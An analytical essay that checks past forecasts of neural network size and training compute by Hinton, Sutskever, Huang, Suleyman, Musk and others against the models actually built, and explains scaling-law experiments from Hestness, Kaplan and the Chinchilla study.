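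The number of weights grew much faster than the same doubling time would predict. At that rate, networks would have gone from a billion weights in 2016 to 3.2 billion in 2020, but GPT-3 had 55 times that many. Weights grew faster than neurons because layers became much wider, which gave each neuron many more connections.

Other ways of counting neurons change how accurate the forecast looks. DeepSeek-V3 uses only nine experts per layer on each token, so it has 1.1 million active units, fewer than GPT-3. By that measure, the textbook's forecast was nine times too high. Counting repeated units separately gives a far larger number. Image networks repeat the same unit at every position in a picture, and the usual figure of 650,000 neurons for AlexNet includes all the copies. GPT-3 likewise applies its units to each of up to 2,048 tokens in a passage. Counting every copy gives GPT-3 9.7 billion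 neurons, one-eighth as many as the brain, which would make the forecast thousands of times too low.

| Forecast | What is counted | Forecast value | What was built | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, for 2021 | all weights, sparse models included | 1 trillion | 1.6 trillion (Switch Transformer) | 0.6 |
| Hinton, for 2021 | all weights, sparse models included | 1 trillion | 10 trillion (M6-10T) | 0.1 |
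| Hinton, for 2021 | weights of dense models | 1 trillion | 175 billion (GPT-3, 2020) | 5.7 |
| Hinton, for 2021 | weights of dense models | 1 trillion | 540 billion (PaLM, 2022) | 1.9 |
| Textbook trend, May 2020 | stored hidden units | 2.7 million | 4.7 million (GPT-3) | 0.6 |
| Textbook trend, December 2024 | stored hidden units | 10 million | 30.6 million (DeepSeek-V3) | 0.3 |
| Textbook trend, December 2024 | hidden units active on one token | 10 million | 1.1 million (DeepSeek-V3) | 9 |
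| Textbook trend, May 2020 | hidden units, with a copy for every token | 2.7 million | 9.7 billion (GPT-3) | 0.0003 |

Stored units seem the fairest choice for a comparison with the brain, since a neuron exists once and remains whether or not it fires. But the forecast values depend on the year in which the trend line reaches the brain's number of neurons. If that year is 2050 instead of 2056, all of the textbook's error factors rise almost sixfold.

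### Estimates without a deadline

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, compared the speed of machines and brains in slides for a February 2016 lecture at the Collège de France (LeCun, 2016). He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 10⁴ synapses each and 10 signals per synapse per second to get 10¹⁶ operations per second for the brain. NVIDIA's Titan-Z, a $3,000 graphics card, could perform 8 × 10¹². LeCun asked whether machines were only a factor of 10,000 away from the brain and suggested that the real gap was wider.

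LeCun set no date, so we can't calculate an error factor, but we can update the hardware comparison. Three of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs at their full 16-bit rating exceed 10¹⁶ operations per second. This slightly overstates the newer chip's advantage, because the Titan-Z figure is for numbers longer than 16 bits. Three chips plainly do not match a brain, so either LeCun was right that 10¹⁶ is too low or raw speed is a poor measure of what a brain does.

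Hinton had become less specific by November 2020. In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Godfather Geoff Hinton*, he said that deep learning would be able to do everything, but that this would need "a massive increase in scale", in both network size and data, and "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs". He gave the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, as an example of such a breakthrough.

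This statement gives no size or date, so it is more a condition for human-level AI than a forecast, but developers' progress towards meeting it can still be checked. Kimi K3 has 16 times as many total parameters as GPT-3, but would need about 36 times as many as it has to reach the 100 trillion that Hinton attributed to the brain. Training data has grown faster, with Kimi K2 trained on 52 times as many tokens as GPT-3.

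Hinton remarked in the same interview that people have a huge number of parameters relative to the amount of data they receive. Developers have since moved language models further from this ratio, which may be important to how people learn. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, and Kimi K2 on about 15.

### What three pioneers thought scaling would not fix

In a 2015 review, LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton predicted many more successes for deep learning because it needs little engineering by hand and so "can easily take advantage of increases" in computation and data. They expected new algorithms to speed up this progress.

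Six years later, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) observed in their Turing Award lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*, that deep learning systems generally work a lot better with a lot more data and computation. GPT-3 wrote noticeably better text than GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and chatbots kept improving as they grew. The three researchers still expected scaling up to improve existing systems "a lot", but they now added that it could not by itself overcome some fundamental deficiencies.

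"Deep Learning for AI", a 2021 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, listed three weaknesses of current systems. They needed too many examples or trials to learn, compared with people. They coped poorly when conditions differed from those in training, whereas people can adapt after a few examples. And deep learning worked best for perception and other quick, intuitive tasks, while its use for problems that require a deliberate sequence of steps was "still in its infancy".

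Deliberate reasoning has changed the most since then. Larger models got better at it, but the big improvement came from the new post-training methods of late 2024. This fits the claim that scale alone would not be enough. However, the lecture had proposed new network designs, such as groups of neurons that represent whole objects or weights that adapt at several speeds, whereas developers kept the transformer and changed how they trained it.

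The evidence on adaptation is more mixed. Brown and colleagues showed in 2020 that GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, and that larger models did this better than smaller ones. Size therefore helped with quick adaptation, at least for tasks that fit in a prompt. But models still need a lot of data, and Kimi K2 was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

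The word "alone" makes the lecture's central claim very hard to refute. No company has kept its methods fixed while making a network a thousand times larger, because improving the methods was always easier than waiting for larger networks. So when a deficiency shrinks, either the extra scale or the new methods could be the reason.

### Ilya Sutskever, from scale to research

Ilya Sutskever, who studied under Hinton, worked on AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, is probably the best-known advocate of larger networks. His emphasis has changed over time, and each version of his view implies something different about hardware.

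In an interview with Beyer in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, Sutskever recalls that work on a training method during his doctorate convinced him that with a very large, deep network and a lot of data, "you will almost necessarily succeed". In a guest post quoted in ArnoldIT's *Deep Learning in 4000 Words* (2015), he applies the same idea to the past, writing that slow computers had kept networks tiny, that tiny networks cannot do anything very well, and that datasets had also been too small.

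In a talk on VoiceTube from Sutskever's years at Google, a colleague says that Sutskever "keeps saying, bigger is better". The colleague thought making networks a hundred times faster and bigger was an easy way to improve them, because existing networks were too small, or trained too briefly, to absorb all the information in their data. But he did not think size would be enough. Parameter counts grew more than a hundredfold between the talk and GPT-3.

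By 2023 Sutskever no longer saw chips as the obstacle. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked which ideas he could not try on current hardware, Sutskever replied that hardware was "just not an issue". He would have liked cheaper hardware, and perhaps faster data transfer between memory and processor, but he thought that only a chip's cost per operation and the cost of the whole system really mattered. He expected training text to run out one day. He also cautioned that scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next word, and that the link between that and reasoning is complicated.

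In April 2023, Sutskever predicted that neural networks would grow more slowly than they had from GPT-1 to GPT-3. According to Stanford eCorner's *The Future of Deep Learning* (2023), he explained that the earlier jump had been quick because the data centres already existed, and someone only had to decide to use them for a single training run. Companies now had to build the data centres first. He said larger networks would "of course" be better, but they would take a lot of effort and money.

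He gave no number, but he was right about the direction, at least for OpenAI. The GPT series seems to have grown far more slowly after GPT-3, and GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. But across the industry, frontier training compute kept growing about fivefold a year.

### "Pre-training will end"

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and started a company called Safe Superintelligence. Late that year he told Reuters that the results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall* calls this "a big deal" because of who said it. In December he went further at NeurIPS, the field's main conference, and said that pretraining "as we know it will unquestionably end". Earlier in the talk, according to a transcript in *Pre training Is Dead*, he had credited all the progress of recent years to very large networks trained on huge datasets.

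Ilya Sutskever argued that compute keeps growing through better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters, but data does not, because "we have but one internet", as quoted in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*. He compared data to a fossil fuel and said the field had reached peak data. Maginative's *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods* reports that he expected later systems to reason and act as agents, which would make them less predictable.

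This argument accepts that hardware will improve and that larger networks will become trainable, but disputes how much benefit they would bring. Suppose a developer has 100 times as much compute as Kimi K2 took and divides the increase equally between parameters and text. The new model would need 155 trillion tokens. If that much good text does not exist, the developer can still use all the compute by making the network larger, but doing so will be less worthwhile.

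Two years after Sutskever predicted the end of pretraining "as we know it", developers are still pretraining the largest models they have disclosed, such as Kimi K3. But post-training has taken a growing share of the compute. Sutskever set no deadline, and almost any change in methods would fit his wording. He was right about the shift towards reasoning, which had already begun when he spoke.

### Another hundredfold

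Sutskever's most specific claim about size, made in an interview with Patel (*Ilya Sutskever — We're moving from the age of scaling*), is that a further hundredfold increase in scale would make AI different "for sure", though he does not believe it would transform everything. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years, and says the field is returning to research now that scale is so big. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, dates the conversation to 25 November.

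His two main reasons are that pretraining data is finite and that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares a model to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorised every technique. Another student who did well after only 100 hours would probably have the better career. On this view, more of the same training raises test scores without producing the broader competence they are supposed to measure.

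Earlier hundredfold increases had large effects. GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and GPT-4 took an estimated 67 times as much compute as GPT-3. Nor is there anything in the scaling laws to make the next increase less valuable than the last in proportional terms. Using the figure from Kaplan and colleagues, a hundredfold increase in parameters multiplies the loss by

$$0.95^{\log_2 100} \approx 0.71$$

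wherever one starts. But this holds only with ample data, which is the condition that Sutskever thinks will fail.

Sutskever argued that important ideas have rarely needed the most compute available. AlexNet used two GPUs, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that the transformer became important only because researchers tested it at larger and larger scales, and he agreed. So these examples seem to show that a small company can find an important idea, but not that it can establish how important it is.

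Sutskever has an interest in whether ideas matter more than maximum scale. His company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion, while Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. The belief that ideas matter more suits the company with less compute, as a belief in scale suited OpenAI when it was raising money to buy chips. This is a reason to rely on his arguments more than on his authority.

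No later model has tested the claim directly. One independent analyst estimates the largest models of 2026 at only 2.6 times the compute of Grok 4, which came out before the interview. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a run 100 times the size of Grok 4's would arrive in 2028.

AI became much more capable in the year after Sutskever's interview without any known hundredfold increase in scale. This supports his view that scale is not the only source of progress, but it fits less well with his prediction in the same interview that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". He later softened that prediction, writing on X that scaling would keep producing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

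OpenAI and Anthropic also do not publish enough about their training to show whether the progress came from research or from another kind of scaling. Sutskever had heard that companies were spending more compute on reinforcement learning than on pretraining, but he said he "wouldn't even call it scaling". Someone who does call it scaling could reasonably conclude that the age of scaling continued through 2026.

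He did give a date range for one forecast. Asked when a system would be able to learn as well as a person, and so become superhuman, he answered 5 to 20 years, or between late 2030 and late 2045.

### Which predictions people remember

All of these cases come from people who are famous partly because large networks worked. A researcher who predicted in 2016 that networks would stop growing at 10 billion weights is less likely to have become famous enough for people to search their old interviews. The sample therefore leans towards forecasters who were right about scale.

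*Ilya Sutskever*, a blog post about a lecture he gave at MIT in February 2018, praises his "famous prediction" that simply training bigger language models would achieve surprising results. GPT-1 appeared four months after the lecture, and the prediction now looks prescient, but it specified no model size, date or measure of surprise, so hardly any outcome would have clearly shown it to be wrong.

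Patel asked Sutskever which of his concrete predictions from 2015 had turned out wrong, and Sutskever could not recall any. He did remember making aggressive bets around 2016 that deep learning would go very far, though he said he may have believed them "only 50% on the inside". Nobody can now check those bets, and if he only half believed them, they deserve less credit for coming true than their boldness suggests.

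Hinton looks like an excellent forecaster or an overcautious one depending on which sentence one picks from his interview with Robinson. He forecast a trillion weights, but he also said that it might be a very long time before computers understood poetry, jokes or satire as well as people do, and the headline came from that remark. He thought it would probably be "quite a long time" before anyone needed to worry about machines taking over. In The New Yorker, he says that nobody knows how to prevent AI systems from ever wanting to take control.

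A rough calculation shows how little a single hit can prove. Suppose 20 researchers guess the size of future networks at random, and each guess is equally likely to fall anywhere from 100 times too low to 100 times too high on a logarithmic scale. Each has about a 15% chance of landing within a factor of two of the right answer. The chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1 - 0.85^{20} \approx 96\%$$

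If people later quote only the guess that proved most accurate, it will look like insight. Hinton's forecast is better evidence than a guess selected this way, because he was already prominent when he made it and he gave a number and a deadline. But he was accurate on only one question, by a measure chosen afterwards, which is weak support for trusting the next prediction of a thousandfold increase.

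Sceptics also remember selectively. In 2020, commenters on the Slashdot excerpt responded to Hinton by citing older failures, such as John McCarthy's 1963 goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Another commenter estimated that deep learning was "a solid 10 years away" from threatening any job that takes more thought than a security guard's. That forecast comes due in November 2030, but hardly anyone will check it because its author is anonymous.

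## Predictions by chip makers and company heads compared with what was built

Chip makers and heads of AI companies have given far bigger numbers than Hinton did, and most of their forecasts were at least ten times too high. Some of the biggest numbers, such as a company's claim that its machine can hold a model with 120 trillion parameters, describe the machine's memory and are not forecasts. Whether anyone trains such a model also depends on money, the supply of text, and whether a smaller model would be good enough.

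### Machines built for models that nobody trained

In August 2021 Cerebras, a Californian company that makes each of its chips from an entire silicon wafer, announced that a cluster of them could run a network with 120 trillion parameters. That was about a hundred times the size of the largest networks of the time. *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*, a WIRED article from that month, explains how the system worked. Cerebras put the parameters in a separate box of memory, called MemoryX, and did only the calculations on the wafer, so the size of the box set the limit on the model. The largest box held 2.4 petabytes:

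$$\frac{2.4 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bytes}}{1.2 \times 10^{14}\ \text{parameters}} = 20\ \text{bytes per parameter}$$

A 16-bit weight takes two bytes, but the usual training method also stores several other numbers for each parameter, which brings the total to about 16 bytes. So the claim was reasonable as a statement about memory. Andrew Feldman, the head of Cerebras, acknowledged that the company had tested with "synthetic parameters" and had not trained a model, because no model of that size existed.

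Calculation would have been a much bigger obstacle than memory. Cerebras said that a cluster could link up to 192 of its machines, and it later rated a group of 16 at 120 petaflops for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. At that rate the full cluster performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Training a dense network of 120 trillion parameters on the 300 billion tokens used for GPT-3 would take

$$\frac{6 \times 1.2 \times 10^{14} \times 3 \times 10^{11}}{1.44 \times 10^{18}} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{8}\ \text{seconds}$$

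or nearly five years at full speed, and the network would see only one token for every 400 parameters. A sparse model would need much less arithmetic, but Cerebras's headline number did not depend on any particular design.

Cerebras did build and sell the machines. The largest of its own Cerebras-GPT language models, released in 2023, had 13 billion parameters. When the company introduced a faster system in 2024, it advertised room for 24 trillion parameters, a fifth of the earlier figure of 120 trillion. Later that year, Cerebras and Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, demonstrated training of a model with 1 trillion parameters. There is no public record of anyone training a finished model near 120 trillion parameters on Cerebras hardware.

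In March 2022, the British chip company Graphcore announced a supercomputer for 2024 that would support models of up to 500 trillion parameters and cost about $120 million. The company named it the Good computer, after Jack Good, a mathematician who wrote about "ultraintelligent" machines in the 1960s. The plan allowed for up to 4 petabytes of memory, or 8 bytes per parameter. The usual training method takes about twice that, so the machine might have held a model that it could not train in the usual way. The Good computer never appeared. Graphcore struggled to sell its chips against NVIDIA's, and the Japanese investor SoftBank bought the company in July 2024.

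### A hundred trillion parameters by 2023

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, predicted in April 2021 that models with several trillion parameters would be in use in 2022, and models with more than 100 trillion by 2023. At the pace of growth from GPT-1 to GPT-3, networks would have reached 100 trillion parameters early in 2022, so Huang had allowed for a slowdown, but the actual slowdown was much larger.

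Feldman gave the same number for a specific model. "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters," he told WIRED, adding that it would not be ready for several years. GPT-4 came out 19 months later with a reported 1.8 trillion parameters, so both men's error factor is

$$\frac{100}{1.8} \approx 56$$

The reported size of GPT-4 comes from a leak, but even if the model were three times larger, the predictions would still have been almost 20 times too high. Huang's prediction was 10 times too high compared with M6-10T, a sparse model that Alibaba trained only lightly. Even Kimi K3, from 2026, is far smaller than he predicted.

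Taken very literally, Huang's prediction may have been right. In late 2021 researchers at the Chinese video company Kuaishou and ETH Zurich described Persia, a system they had tested on recommendation models with up to 100 trillion parameters. Most of those parameters are in huge lookup tables, and each prediction uses only a tiny part of the tables. In 2022 a Chinese team ran a language-model design with 14.5 trillion parameters on a Sunway supercomputer and reported that the system could handle 174 trillion. Like Cerebras's, these were tests of capacity, and neither produced a finished language model of these sizes.

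The two forecasts were wrong mostly because developers used much of their extra compute to train on more text instead of adding parameters. Hardware also limited model size. Training a dense model with 100 trillion parameters would have taken nearly nine times GPT-4's compute, even with as little text as GPT-3 was trained on.

### Suleyman's first thousandfold increase

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later the chatbot company Inflection AI, made a forecast that is easier to check because it specified an amount of growth and a deadline. In September 2023 he said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that developers would be training models "1,000x larger than they currently are in the next three years". He also said that Inflection's models, using "the compute that we have", would be 100 times larger than the frontier models of the time within 18 months.

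Suleyman probably meant training compute. Later in the interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, described Inflection's plan as a training run 10 or 100 times larger than GPT-4's, and Suleyman did not correct him. If Suleyman meant parameters, he was predicting 1,800 trillion, 640 times as many as Kimi K3 has.

GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the forecast of a thousandfold increase implies a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by September 2026. The largest run on Epoch AI's record in mid-2026, Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which makes the forecast about 40 times too high. An independent analyst estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models of 2026, which would make it about 15 times too high.

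A secret run is unlikely to rescue the forecast. *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026), a Russian news report, cites Epoch AI's finding that the world's largest AI data centre in early November was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with computing power equal to about 1.11 million of NVIDIA's H100 chips. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. If the whole site trained one model at 40% utilisation, reaching 2 × 10²⁸ would take

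$$\frac{2 \times 10^{28}}{1.11 \times 10^{6} \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4} \approx 4.6 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds}$$

or about 17 months. Training in 8-bit numbers would roughly halve that, but a run finishing by September 2026 would have had to start long before the site reached this size.

Suleyman's forecast implied tenfold growth a year. Extending the historical trend of fivefold growth a year would have given a factor of 125 over three years, or 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is eight times closer to what happened. If growth continues at the historical rate from the analyst's estimate, a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP will arrive around the middle of 2028, less than two years later than he predicted.

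In the same interview, Suleyman said he thought a single training run costing $10 billion was at least five years away, and that each new generation of chips gives two to three times as much computation per dollar. These claims are hard to reconcile with his forecast. Sam Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. At the same prices, a run a thousand times larger would cost $100 billion, and two generations of chips at the top of Suleyman's range would reduce that only to about $11 billion. Altman's figure may cover more than the final run, so this is not a strict contradiction, but the sceptical part of the interview has proved much more accurate than the optimistic part.

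The prediction about Inflection was worse. The company had announced plans for a cluster of 22,000 H100s. Running all of them at 40% utilisation for the entire 18 months gives

$$22{,}000 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4 \times 4.7 \times 10^{7} \approx 4 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

which is 20 times GPT-4's compute. Even 8-bit training would have reached only about 40 times, with no chips left over to serve customers. Suleyman could have done this sum in 2023 with better figures than anyone outside the company had.

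In March 2024 Inflection released Inflection-2.5, which it said had taken 40% of GPT-4's training compute. Suleyman's forecast was 250 times too high. According to TED, he became head of Microsoft AI the same month, a year before the forecast's deadline. Inflection then turned to business customers and stopped trying to build the largest models. Microsoft had far more chips, but Bloomberg (2025) reported that its deal with OpenAI limited what Suleyman could build there until the companies revised it.

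### The second thousandfold increase

In April 2026 Suleyman predicted "another 1000x increase in effective compute" by the end of 2028. Digital Today reported that MIT Technology Review published his article on 8 April. The forecast appears in *The Exponential Compute Ramp* (Suleyman, 2026), a longer version on his website.

Researchers usually use "effective compute" to mean the number of operations multiplied by a factor that accounts for better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same result with half the operations, effective compute doubles on the same hardware. But Suleyman defines it as the number of calculations a computer can actually run during a training job, allowing for time lost to data delays. He lists better algorithms among the sources of progress and says that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months.

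The choice of definition decides whether the forecast is bold. It covers about 2.7 years. Fivefold annual growth over that time multiplies training compute by about 80, and halving every eight months adds a factor of about 17:

$$5^{2.73} \times 2^{32.8/8} \approx 81 \times 17 \approx 1{,}400$$

Suleyman's prediction is slightly below what existing trends would give if it includes gains from better algorithms. If it covers only the number of calculations, it would require growth of about 12.5-fold a year, and would be 12 times too high if the existing trend continued. He says training compute rose a trillionfold between 2010 and 2025, which is only about 6.3-fold a year.

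Effective compute is also much harder to measure than the operations in a training run. An analyst has to estimate how much compute an older method would have needed to match a new model, and the answer varies with the benchmark. Suleyman did not give a starting value or say whether the increase applies to one training run or to all of a company's computing power. People will probably still be able to argue in January 2029 about whether his prediction came true.

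### Musk's models with 6 and 10 trillion parameters

Elon Musk told investors in November 2025 that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reports that it was already in training and due in early 2026. In April 2026 Musk posted a list of seven models in training at Colossus 2, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. Band Protocol's *Elon Musk SpaceXAI Colossus 2* reproduces the list. By May the name Grok 5 referred to the 10-trillion-parameter model, according to MindStudio's *xAI's Grok Roadmap* (2026).

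Musk's AI company, which SpaceX had bought in February, released smaller models instead, including Grok 4.5. Judging by the comparison in Tech Times, the Grok in service in early June had only about half a trillion parameters. That is far below the 3 trillion given for Grok 4, so either the company had switched to a much smaller model or one of the figures is wrong. Grok 4.6 followed in August (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026) and Grok 4.7 in September (Deutscher, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, 2026).

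The largest recent model for which Musk has reported real progress is Grok 4.8, with 2.5 trillion parameters. In mid-September he said it would finish training that week and start reinforcement learning, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026). It was still in reinforcement learning on 10 November. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that Musk called it "not yet incredible" and expected Grok 5 to beat Claude Opus 5.5 within "2 or 3 months". Schock's *Grok 4.8* (2026) reports that the model had no official release date, price or benchmark results on 6 December.

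Neither the 6-trillion-parameter nor the 10-trillion-parameter model has been released, and it is unclear whether Musk's company finished, paused or abandoned them. If Grok 4.5, at about 1.5 trillion parameters, is the largest model released under the new plan, the 6-trillion forecast is so far four times the actual size. Counting Grok 4.8 would reduce the ratio to 2.4. These errors are small compared with the others, but Musk was predicting only a few months ahead, about a model he said was already in training.

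A shortage of chips does not explain the delay well. If the 10-trillion-parameter model used 4% of its parameters on each token, like Kimi K3, and trained on 100 trillion tokens, it would need 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about a week of Colossus 2's November capacity at 40% utilisation. The site was smaller in April and seven models shared its chips, but the company could have trained this model by December if it had given it priority.

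The problems Musk has described are in software and post-training. His engineers rewrote the software for reinforcement learning and for running models, and spent a long time cleaning training data. IT之家 reports that Grok 4.7 was late, possibly because its training penalised long answers too heavily and led it to stop early on hard tasks.

His hardware forecasts will be easier to check. On 6 December he said that Colossus 2's power capacity, which Epoch AI lists as 1,246 megawatts, would roughly double in about 30 days, according to Tesla Mag's *Colossus 2 doublera « d'ici 30 jours »* (2026). He did not say how many chips that would add, or whether any of them were for a larger Grok.

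| Forecast | Predicted | Deadline | Closest known result | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, April 2021 | over 100 trillion parameters | 2023 | 1.8 trillion (GPT-4, leaked) | at least 56 |
| Feldman, August 2021 | 100 trillion parameters for GPT-4 | "several years" | 1.8 trillion (leaked) | 56 |
| Suleyman, September 2023 | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | September 2026 | 5 × 10²⁶ to 1.3 × 10²⁷ (estimates) | 15 to 40 |
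| Suleyman on Inflection, September 2023 | 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | March 2025 | 8 × 10²⁴ (from Inflection's statement) | 250 |
| Musk, November 2025 | 6 trillion parameters for Grok 5 | early 2026 | 1.5 trillion (Grok 4.5) | 4 so far |

### Commercial interest and inside knowledge

All of these errors are in the same direction, the one that helped the speaker's business. Cerebras needed customers to want enormous models. Mike Demler, a chip analyst, told WIRED that Cerebras's new cluster "only makes sense for training the very largest models". NVIDIA sells more chips if its customers expect to need them. Suleyman was running a start-up that had raised over a billion dollars and was building one of the world's largest supercomputers. His 2026 essay also promotes Microsoft's Maia 200 chip.

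Musk had to consider SpaceX's share sale, which Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) describes as heavily dependent on expectations of future growth. The prospectus, filed in May 2026, was more cautious than his posts. According to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026), SpaceX promised in it only that the next generation would reach "multiple trillions of parameters", which a 2.5-trillion model would satisfy. Companies can be liable for misleading investors in a prospectus, so the vaguer number may better reflect what SpaceX was sure of.

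SpaceX also sells computing power that it does not use for Grok. Google pays it $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs, and Anthropic provided nearly a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, according to Teslarati's *Google wants more of SpaceX, reveals Elon Musk*. A record data centre can therefore be a good investment for Musk even if he never trains a 10-trillion-parameter model in it.

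Still, these people know things that outsiders do not. Chip makers see orders and designs years before the products appear, and heads of AI companies know what their researchers are training. Cerebras had talked to engineers at OpenAI, and Altman was one of its investors. Someone at OpenAI may well have been thinking about 100 trillion parameters in 2021. If so, Feldman's information was correct at the time but went out of date when the case for training smaller models on more text became clear.

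Insiders have also made forecasts that went against their interests, and these were more accurate. Ilya Sutskever's 2023 forecast of slower growth is one example. Suleyman pointed out in his 80,000 Hours interview that developers were getting GPT-3's abilities from models with about 2 billion parameters, and he expected models to keep getting smaller and cheaper to run for at least three to five years. The leading models shrank soon afterwards. Neither forecast would have helped sell supercomputers, which may be why people quote them less often than the thousandfold forecasts.

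## Experiments on how performance improves with size

Hinton, Huang and other forecasters mostly assumed that larger networks would be better. Researchers have tested this since 2017 with scaling experiments, which measure how a network's loss changes as its size, training text or compute grows. Loss falls smoothly as networks grow, but adding parameters reduces it much less if the amount of training text stays the same. This limitation mattered more for the forecasts than anything about chips.

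### How a scaling experiment works

Training several versions of a record-sized network and keeping the best would cost too much, so researchers train many small networks instead. They vary one input, such as the number of parameters, while keeping the others fixed or plentiful. They record each network's final loss, look for a simple curve that closely fits the results, and extend it to sizes they have not trained.

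The curve is usually a power law with a constant added:

$$L(N) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}$$

E is the loss that would remain however large the network became. It is above zero because most sentences can continue in more than one way, so even a perfect model could not always predict the next word. The rest of the loss shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in N, and the exponent α sets that factor.

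At the Chinese company Baidu, Hestness, Narang and colleagues ran what was then the largest study of this kind, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), using about 50 years of GPU time. For translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, they cut large datasets into pieces, each about twice the size of the one before, and searched for the network that did best on each. They found a power law in all four areas.

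The exponents ranged from about 0.07 to 0.35. For word prediction, the loss was inversely proportional to the amount of text raised to the power 0.066, so halving the loss would take about 39,000 times as much text. For image recognition, the exponent was 0.35, so halving the loss would take only seven times as many images.

Better designs lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper. Two quite different kinds of language network had almost the same exponent. Hestness and colleagues also expected every curve to flatten at both ends, because a network trained on very few examples can only guess, and one trained on enough examples reaches a loss that cannot be reduced further. They saw the guessing stage in image recognition, with fewer than about 25 pictures per category, but reached the irreducible loss only on toy problems.

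### The case for very large networks

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues studied transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a power law, with exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for training text and 0.050 for efficiently allocated compute. Varying the ratio of the network's width to its depth 40-fold changed the loss by only a few per cent, which is a good reason to treat the parameter count as the measure of size.

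They then asked how a developer should divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger network and more text, and wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." Larger networks learned more from each token, so reaching a given loss with the least compute meant training a very large network and stopping well before its loss stopped falling. The best network size grew as compute to the power 0.73, while the amount of text grew only as compute to the power 0.27.

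Developers followed this advice for about two years. By early 2022 the largest dense language model had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, but was trained on no more text.

### Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different conclusion at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best model size in three ways.

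"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" used three methods to estimate the exponent relating the best model size to compute. The first was to train models of each size for four different lengths of time and find which had the lowest loss at each level of compute, which gave an exponent of 0.50. The second was to set nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and train models of many sizes on each. Loss plotted against size made a U shape, because small models lacked the capacity to learn from all the text, while the budget allowed too little text for large ones. The lowest points of these curves gave an exponent of 0.49. The third method, fitting a single formula for loss to all the runs, gave 0.46.

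An exponent of about 0.5 means that parameters and text should grow equally fast. The gap between the two recommendations widens as compute grows:

| Increase in compute | Parameters, Kaplan and colleagues | Text, Kaplan and colleagues | Parameters and text, Hoffmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times each |
| 100 times | 29 times | 3.5 times | 10 times each |
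| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 32 times each |

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their answer by training a model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of compute that DeepMind had used for Gopher. They estimated that the best size for that much compute was between 40 and 70 billion parameters, so they gave Chinchilla 70 billion. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. On BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, Chinchilla scored 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%.

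This is strong evidence, because the researchers made the prediction first and then tested it with a compute budget nearly 200 times the largest of their nine. But it is a single comparison, which shows only that 280 billion parameters were too many for that budget. A model with 40 billion or 100 billion might have done as well as Chinchilla.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a dense network with 1 trillion parameters would be the best size only for a developer with 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP of compute and 21 trillion tokens of training data. Hinton was right that researchers would soon be able to train a trillion weights, but Grok 3, in 2025, is thought to be the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. By the same estimate, a network with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 26 times as much compute as Grok 4 took.

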